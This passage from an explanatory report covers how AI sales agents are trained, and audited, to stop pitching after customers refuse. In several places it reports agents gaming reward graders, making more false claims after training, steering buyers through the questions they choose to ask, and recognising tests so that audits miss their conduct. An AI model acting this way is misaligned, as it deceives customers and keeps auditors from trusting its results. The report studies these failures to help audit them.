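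| What the agent does | Willingness | Trust | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the customer's main question directly | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Respects their privacy or offers to disturb them less | 0 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Keeps pitching at length after they say they are busy | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Repeats the same push for three or more turns with nothing new | −0.04 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Gives vague prices, exaggerated guarantees or false urgency | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
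| Asks for the contact again after an explicit refusal | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Asking again after a refusal lowers the customer's patience by as much as six direct answers raise it. The average customer started with a patience of 0.54, so four such requests would use up nearly all of it. The simulated customer can also hang up, so an agent that ignores refusals risks losing the call.

The table controlled only the customers in the test and was not part of the agent's reward in training. During training, a second model played the customer and learned alongside the agent, and it was rewarded for behaving realistically. The sales agent got 80% of its reward from the outcome of the call and the rest from scores for individual turns. Wang and colleagues therefore didn't train the agent to protect the customer's patience, although they measured how that patience changed. The results for the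 larger of their two models were mixed.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who agreed in at least one of three calls | 62.8% | 89.6% |
| Customers who agreed in all three calls | 4.8% | 23.8% |
| Average change in patience during a call | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| Rate of fabricated claims | 2.5% | 8.5% |

In this simulation, the trained agent persuaded more customers and left them more patient, but it also made false claims more than three times as often. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it asked again after a refusal.

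Wang and colleagues' measure of success also rewards some calls that probably should have ended early. Of the 500 test customers, 133 had made their enquiry by accident. The trained agent failed in all three calls with only 52 customers, so at least 81 of the 133 must have agreed at least once. A reward for stopping would give the agent credit for apologising and hanging up when a customer had no interest in a car. It could also subtract points whenever the customer's patience fell, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

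### Learning to quit from real calls

Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, trained GPT-4.1 to decide from the conversation when a salesperson should give up on a telemarketing call. They used 11,627 calls from a European telephone company, worked out in hindsight the best time to quit each one, and trained the model to imitate those decisions. In a simulation on calls it hadn't seen, the model could quit after 60 or 90 seconds. It kept 130 of 132 sales and cut total call time by 36%.

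The salespeople relied heavily on customers saying "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which rarely happened early in a call. The model used less obvious signs. This is good evidence that a model can learn from transcripts to detect when a sale has become unlikely.

However, Manzoor and colleagues wanted to save the salesperson's time for other calls. An AI agent's time costs very little, so the same objective would give it almost no reason to quit. A developer could count the customer's time instead, but there seems to be no published test of this. Even then, the agent would learn to keep making offers to reluctant customers who were likely to give in, unless the reward also counted what those customers lost by buying.

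### The Javo field trial

Returns and complaints can show some of the harm that sales figures don't measure. In the *Selling in the Wild* trial, Tannenbaum set limits on returns, complaints and pressure tactics for Javo, the sales agent. The 10.0% rise in revenue per visitor would count as a success only if Javo stayed within these limits.

| Measure | Limit | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
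| Orders returned | 0.5 percentage points above no agent | 4.0% | 4.1%, no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 0.5 percentage points above no agent | 11.9% | 12.2%, no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.05 above no agent | 0.18 | 0.20, no agent |
| Agent's turns with unsupported claims | 1% | 0.15% | 0.56%, GPT-5.2 |
| Agent's turns with pressure tactics | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05%, GPT-5.2 |

The pressure tactics in the table are false scarcity, false urgency and made-up claims about popularity or reviews. The auditors' instructions also included a label for pressure after a refusal, such as a third offer after "no thanks, just browsing". Tannenbaum reports no result for that label, so the trial doesn't show whether Javo stops when customers say no.

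Javo's training gives some reason for concern. It included 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in real conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress towards a sale, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. A polite goodbye to someone who didn't need the product would therefore count as the worse reply.

Another 34,000 examples taught Javo limits, such as not inventing discounts and passing customers to a human on request. A version trained without them scored slightly higher on the SalesLLM benchmark (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01). But it completed only 58% of a set of retail service tasks that required following store policy, compared with 73% for the full version. Teaching an agent limits may therefore reduce its sales performance only slightly, at least with simulated customers.

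Readers can't fully check these results, which matters because Tannenbaum's company makes Javo. The plan required the upper end of the confidence interval for returns and complaints to stay below the limit, but the paper gives only the averages. The plan also allowed Javo's conversion rate to be up to 10% below human staff's, while the results use a limit of 7%. Javo met both conversion limits, but the paper doesn't explain the change.

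The trial used returns and complaints to check the agent after training. Training on them directly would be difficult because they are rare and arrive late. There were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors, which works out to at most one per 450 conversations with Javo. A developer would also have to work out which of the agent's messages caused each complaint. A follow-up survey would provide more information, including on add-ons customers had forgotten.

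### Paired examples and written principles

A developer could use pairs like Javo's but prefer the reply that ends the sale when the customer has had enough:

| What the customer does | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the protection plan | Goes to checkout | Offers the plan at a discount |
| Says "I'll think about it" | Says how to add the plan later | Warns that the price may rise |
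| Asks to cancel | Cancels and confirms it | Asks for a reason first |
| Refuses all extras, then mentions an old monitor | Mentions the adapter | Says nothing and takes the payment |

The last pair is important because a model trained only on the first three could learn that saying less is always better. The developer should also vary the length and tone of the better replies so that the model doesn't just learn to be brief or polite. Paired training is an established method, but in KnownLieBench its effect was less certain than that of training on good conversations alone. Lying fell from 51% to 45% with paired training, which could be chance. There seems to be no published test of pairs designed to teach a sales agent to stop.

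A developer can also train the model on written principles and the reasons for them. One might be, "Don't repeat an offer after a refusal, because the customer has already decided and another pitch wastes their time." The model would use this principle to criticise and rewrite its own replies, and the developer would train it on the improved versions. Knowing the reason might help the model in cases the rule doesn't cover, such as whether to mention the adapter after a customer says "no extras". This is plausible, but there seems to be no evidence yet from sales agents.

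### How the training can go wrong

When another model grades the agent's replies, the agent may learn what scores well instead of what helps the customer. It might start every further pitch with "No pressure at all!" because the grader counts this as respectful. KnownLieBench reports an unexpected result from training an agent on conversations selected using GPT-5.1's judgements about which contained lies. In later tests without a business incentive to lie, the share of the agent's lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 76%, whether the conversations were selected for honesty or for lying. GPT-5.1 also graded those tests, so its quirks may have affected the result. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring facts that the software records, such as whether the agent cancelled a subscription at the first request.

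An agent can also learn to offer too little. Suppose a developer subtracts $5 for every unsolicited offer, including the first. One in three customers with an old monitor needs the adapter and gains $10 from hearing about it. Mentioning it is worth $3.33 on average, less than the penalty, so the agent learns not to mention it. Penalising only repeated offers avoids this, and the developer can also subtract what customers lose when the agent leaves out something important. The store may not notice these missing offers, because customers rarely complain about an offer they never heard.

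A third problem is that an agent can learn the peculiarities of its simulated customers. Wang and colleagues trained one agent to bargain against a single fixed partner. It reached a deal in 89.7% of games with that partner but only 59.6% with an unfamiliar model. Using several partners didn't solve the problem in their car-sales task. An agent trained with three different customer models persuaded 64.2% of the test customers, while agents trained with just one persuaded 78.8% and 84.6%. When the agent and its simulated customer shared a reward, they learned to raise it together, and the agent's success rate with the test customers dropped to 38.0%.

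If simulated customers always refuse in the same few ways, an agent could learn to respect "No, thanks" but still treat "I'm all set" as an invitation to continue. The developer can make this less likely by taking refusals from real conversations and reserving some wordings for the final test.

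## How can the agent's stopping behaviour be audited?

A store watches its sales most closely, but a rise in sales can't show whether a trained agent stops when it should. Suppose two stores each install a new agent, and in both stores 5 more customers in every 100 buy an add-on. The first store's agent noticed that those customers needed a $15 adapter. The second store's agent talked them into the $149 protection plan, which saves the average buyer $18. The second store earned more from the extra sales, even though its agent behaved worse.

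*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a compliance manager at a travel website that introduced an AI assistant six months ago. The share of visitors who book is up 3.1% on the previous quarter, and the board wants to know whether the assistant steers travellers towards packages that pay a higher commission. The manager can't say, because the site's trials record only who booked.

### The same traveller, two messages

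A paired counterfactual test runs the same case twice with one thing changed and compares the results. In TourMart, each case is a simulated traveller considering one travel package. In one run, the traveller reads a message from a booking agent instructed to maximise commission. In the other, they read a plain template listing the package, its total price, the commission rate and any extras.

A language model plays the traveller, reads each message, and rates how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seems, and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed formula converts these ratings into a dollar adjustment. For a traveller with a $2,000 budget, for example, a message that raises the fit rating from 0 to 0.5 makes the package seem worth $30 more. The traveller accepts if the package's value minus its price, plus this adjustment, reaches a set threshold.

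With Qwen-14B as the traveller, the 143 pairs came out as follows. (Liu gives the 12 and the 1, and the other two numbers follow from the acceptance rates.)

| | Accepted after the plain message | Refused after the plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after the commission message | 69 | 12 |
| Refused after the commission message | 1 | 61 |

Travellers accepted 81 packages after the commission message and 70 after the plain one, a difference of 11 in 143, or 7.69 percentage points.

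The exact McNemar test shows how easily chance could produce this result. It ignores the 130 pairs in which both messages led to the same decision. If the message made no difference, each of the other 13 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible outcomes. One of these has 13 heads and another 13 have exactly 12 heads, so 14 outcomes are at least this lopsided towards heads, and another 14 towards tails. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is therefore 28/8,192, or 0.0034, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

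With Llama-3.1-8B as the traveller, five pairs favoured the commission message and none favoured the plain one. This is the most extreme result five pairs can give, but its p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. An auditor therefore needs at least six pairs with different decisions to have any chance of a significant result. When Liu extended this test to 270 pairs, eight favoured the commission message and none favoured the plain one (p = 0.008).

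Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote a figure of 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That figure would overstate the effect in real sessions, because Liu selected packages close to the traveller's threshold, where a message could change the decision. If only a fifth of real sessions were that close to the threshold, and messages had no effect on the others, the figure would be about 1.5 per 100. But the test also missed any steering in the agent's choice of package, because it kept the package the same in both runs.

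The two messages also differed in more than their purpose. The plain one disclosed the commission rate, and 55.9% of the booking agent's messages were refusals or hedges instead of sales pitches. Matching the same data more strictly gives 409 pairs and different effect sizes. In a cleaner test, the agent would write both messages, and only its instruction about commission would differ.

### What simulated travellers leave open

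TourMart used only simulated travellers, so it can't show how many real travellers would change their minds. The results also depended on which model played the traveller. After the plain message, the Llama traveller accepted 61% of packages and the Qwen traveller 49%.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on airline and retail service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people tended to object. They also rated the agent too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents' success rates with simulated customers differed from those with Americans by about 15 percentage points on average. The simulations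 overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones.

A cooperative simulated customer may never refuse anything. An auditor can partly work around this by writing the refusals in advance and using the simulation only to observe what the agent does next.

### Putting a price on influence

A test that counts only how often an influence works can't distinguish strong influences from very strong ones, because both succeed nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, addressed this problem for agents that shop for customers. They showed an agent two matched products, added a sales sentence to one and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures how much the sentence is worth to the seller. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models. The table shows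 some results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| What the seller adds | Chosen at equal prices | Price increase at which it is chosen half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that over 10,000 customers chose this best-seller | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", while the other product says 1 in 10 returns it | 72% | 22.3% |

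The best-seller claim is worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones and the neutral sentence less than $3, but the two look equally powerful when prices are equal. Counting choices at equal prices also puts the last two rows in the wrong order, because the stock warning wins more choices but is worth far less.

These prices are rough because rewording the task moved some of them by up to 8 percentage points, and each product category had only six pairs of products. A high figure may also mean that price has little effect on the model's choices. For example, Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more.

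An auditor could apply the same method to a store's agent. In the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight every time, when it cost about $750 more on average. By varying that price difference, an auditor could find how large it must be before the agent mentions the flight only half the time. An agent that stops mentioning the sponsored flight once it costs $20 more does much less harm than one that still mentions it when it costs $700 more. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a seller's agent.

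### Steering by asking

An agent can also steer customers by choosing what to ask, as Li found with GPT-6 Sol. Counting offers would miss this, and reading the transcript might too. One of Li's two pairs of headphones is more comfortable, and the other is better on a third feature. The agent asks about comfort and battery life but not the third feature, and a simple statistical program then recommends a pair.

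| | Customer who cares most about comfort | Customer who cares most about the third feature |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of comfort, third feature, battery life | 68%, 22%, 10% | 22%, 68%, 10% |
| Honest answer | Comfort | Comfort |
| Value of the more comfortable pair | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Value of the other pair, which the program recommends | 0.525 | 0.801 |

The two transcripts are identical, but the recommendation is wrong for one customer and right for the other. An auditor who has only the transcript can't tell which customer it came from.

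Li also had GPT-5.4 mini judge 20 conversations in which the agent had instructions to ask about the sponsored product's strength and avoid its rival's. The judge rated the final recommendation consistent with the customer's answer in all 20, although in five the customer lost more than 0.05 on the value scale. But it also judged that the agent's question failed to cover the main trade-off between the products in all 20. Auditors should therefore check an agent's questions as well as its recommendations. They can also switch which product is sponsored and see whether the agent's question changes.

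### What DarkBench covers

A deployer might hope to use *DarkBench*, a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, instead of building its own. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent its 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models check all the replies for six kinds of behaviour. They found manipulation in 48% of replies on average, though they had written the prompts to provoke it.

Two of DarkBench's six categories are less relevant to a store than their names suggest. "Brand bias" means favouring the chatbot maker's own products, as when a Meta model ranks Llama first, and it appeared in 29% of replies. "User retention" means encouraging a sense of friendship with the user, not offering discounts to customers who want to cancel. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so an agent could score perfectly and still pitch a protection plan three times to a customer who keeps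 refusing. Kran and colleagues say that DarkBench doesn't cover nagging or attempts to shame people into accepting, and that they couldn't test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots.

### Five proposed measures

The measures below are a proposal based on the combined rule, not an established standard. Each is a fraction, so auditors can compare agents that handle different numbers of customers.

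| Measure | Number counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Offers after a decision | Conversations in which the agent makes an unsolicited offer after the customer has chosen, without one of the four grounds for reopening the choice | Conversations in which the customer chooses a product |
| Offers after a refusal | Conversations in which the agent repeats a refused offer, though the customer hasn't asked about it or revealed a relevant new fact | Conversations in which the customer refuses an offer |
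| Effect of commission | Test cases with an offer only when the store earns commission, minus those with an offer only when it earns none | All paired test cases |
| Missed warnings | Test cases in which the agent fails to mention a problem the auditor has planted, such as a missing adapter | Test cases with a planted problem |
| Returns and regret | Customers who return a purchase or later say they regret it | All customers in the group |

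To measure the effect of commission, the auditor has to remove every trace of the store's interest, including instructions to favour sponsors and any product scores based on profit margins. Changing only the commission percentage may show almost no effect, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the flight tests.

Missed warnings are on the list because an agent that never volunteers anything would do perfectly on the three measures above it.

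The store would randomly choose some customers to receive fewer offers, then compare their returns and regret with those of the other customers some weeks later. It should divide the number of returns or regretted purchases by all the customers in each group, not by the number of purchases. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 customers buy something from the usual agent and 40 of them regret it. With fewer offers, 400 buy and 32 regret it. Regret per purchase is 8% in both groups, but regret per customer is 4.0% with the usual agent and 3.2% with fewer offers. The store should also report that the usual agent made 92 more sales per 1,000 customers that they didn't regret, which is a benefit of its extra offers. The store would need about 8,500 customers in each group to reliably detect a difference in regret this small.

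### Counting offers after a refusal

These five invented log entries show how an auditor would count repeated offers.

| What the customer refuses or puts off | What happens next | Repeated offer? |
|---|---|---|
| The protection plan | The agent goes to checkout | No |
| The protection plan | The agent offers it again at 10% off | Yes |
| The protection plan | The customer mentions working on building sites, and the agent says the plan covers drops | No |
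| A travel case | The customer asks what else there is, and the agent's list includes the case | No |
| The protection plan ("I'll think about it") | The agent warns that the price may rise | Yes |

The rate in this small sample is 2/5, or 40%. Suppose the full log has 2,000 conversations, of which 400 include a refusal, and the agent repeats the offer in 40 of those 400. The rate is then 40/400, or 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Dividing by all 2,000 conversations would give a misleadingly low rate of 2%, because 1,600 of them contain no refusal.

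### When the AI judge is wrong

Few stores will pay people to read every conversation, so an AI judge will probably do most of the counting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for its errors. People first label a sample of conversations, which shows how often the judge is right. The corrected rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

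Here p is the rate the judge reports, q₁ is the share of real repeated offers it detects, and q₀ is the share of conversations without repeated offers that it correctly marks as having none.

Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of conversations with a repeated offer and correctly passes 95% of those without one. If 40 of the 400 conversations with a refusal contain a repeated offer, the judge flags 36 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 360. It therefore flags 54 conversations, or 13.5%. The formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.10, the true rate.

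False alarms matter more as the agent improves. If the true rate were 1%, the same judge would flag almost 6% of conversations, most of them wrongly.

Comparing two agents is riskier, because the judge may be better at spotting one agent's repeated offers than the other's. Suppose a blunt agent repeats refused offers in 10% of cases, and a polite one does so in 12% but always begins with "No pressure at all!" The judge catches 90% of the blunt agent's repeated offers but only 60% of the polite agent's, and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining cases for both. The reported rates are then 13.5% for the blunt agent and 11.6% for the polite one, which is the wrong order. Correcting both figures with the blunt agent's error rates widens the gap, giving 10% and 7.8%.

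*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found, in real data from two models answering biology questions, that applying one shared correction to both made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. People should therefore label a sample from each version of an agent before anyone compares the versions.

Auditors should also check that the judge returned verdicts, because software faults made agents look better in the replication of the flight tests.

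### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of the leading developers did best. The study did not measure whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Its transcripts were mostly of general chat and coding, so the figures for shopping conversations could differ.

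A paired test fails if the agent recognises both runs as tests and makes no offer in either. The measured effect of commission is then zero, even if the agent pushes sponsored products on real customers.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial check in which Beam's developers compared how often the model said it was being tested in safety tests with how often it said so in real use. The rates were similar except in one test that tried to get the model to break its rules. The developers warn that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

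A store can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by using its real catalogue and system prompt, and by starting from real conversations with the personal details removed. It can then compare the results with its ordinary logs. If the agent repeats refused offers in 1% of tests but 10% of real conversations, the tests are a poor guide to its behaviour, whatever the reason.

### Who can measure what

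| | Deployer | Regulator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers after a decision or refusal | Yes, from its logs | Yes, if it can demand the logs | Yes, by posing as a customer |
| Effect of commission | Yes | If it can order the test | No, because the researcher can't change the commission |
| Missed warnings | Yes | Yes | In part, for example by mentioning an old monitor |
| Returns and regret | Yes | If it can order a randomised trial | Only with the deployer's help |

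The deployer can measure the most but also has the strongest reason to choose definitions that make the agent look good, such as dividing by all 2,000 conversations. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is official guidance for British businesses. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it recommends A/B tests, which compare two versions of an agent, and unit tests, which check one behaviour at a time. A unit test could check whether the agent mentions the plan again after "No, thanks". The guidance also calls for an experienced person to keep monitoring the agent.

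Even a deployer's logs are incomplete, because customers may decide what to buy before they arrive. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their visits to twenty large retailers. In 89% of store visits that followed an assistant's product recommendation, the store had no sign that an assistant was involved. A store's agent might therefore treat a customer who has already chosen as undecided, and an auditor relying on the agent's logs could make the same mistake.

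A regulator can correct for the deployer's bias if it has the power to demand logs and order tests. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would come under the Act's strictest rules as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function must now undergo independent audits and provide access to data. These duties don't extend to an ordinary shop's agent. Liu writes that laws in several countries forbid manipulation but don't specify how to measure it, so a regulator would still have to choose its own measures.

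Outside researchers can pose as customers without anyone's permission, but they have to run each test many times. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI services three times each. When they repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted different names for the same product as different products. With so much random variation, comparing one conversation that includes an offer with one that doesn't proves very little.

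Researchers also have to test the service that customers use. Many studies instead send their questions through an API, the connection that developers use to reach a model directly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, and on average the two answers shared only 12% of their source websites. The difference could be larger for a store's agent, because testing the underlying model directly leaves out the store's system prompt, which may contain the instruction to mention the plan.
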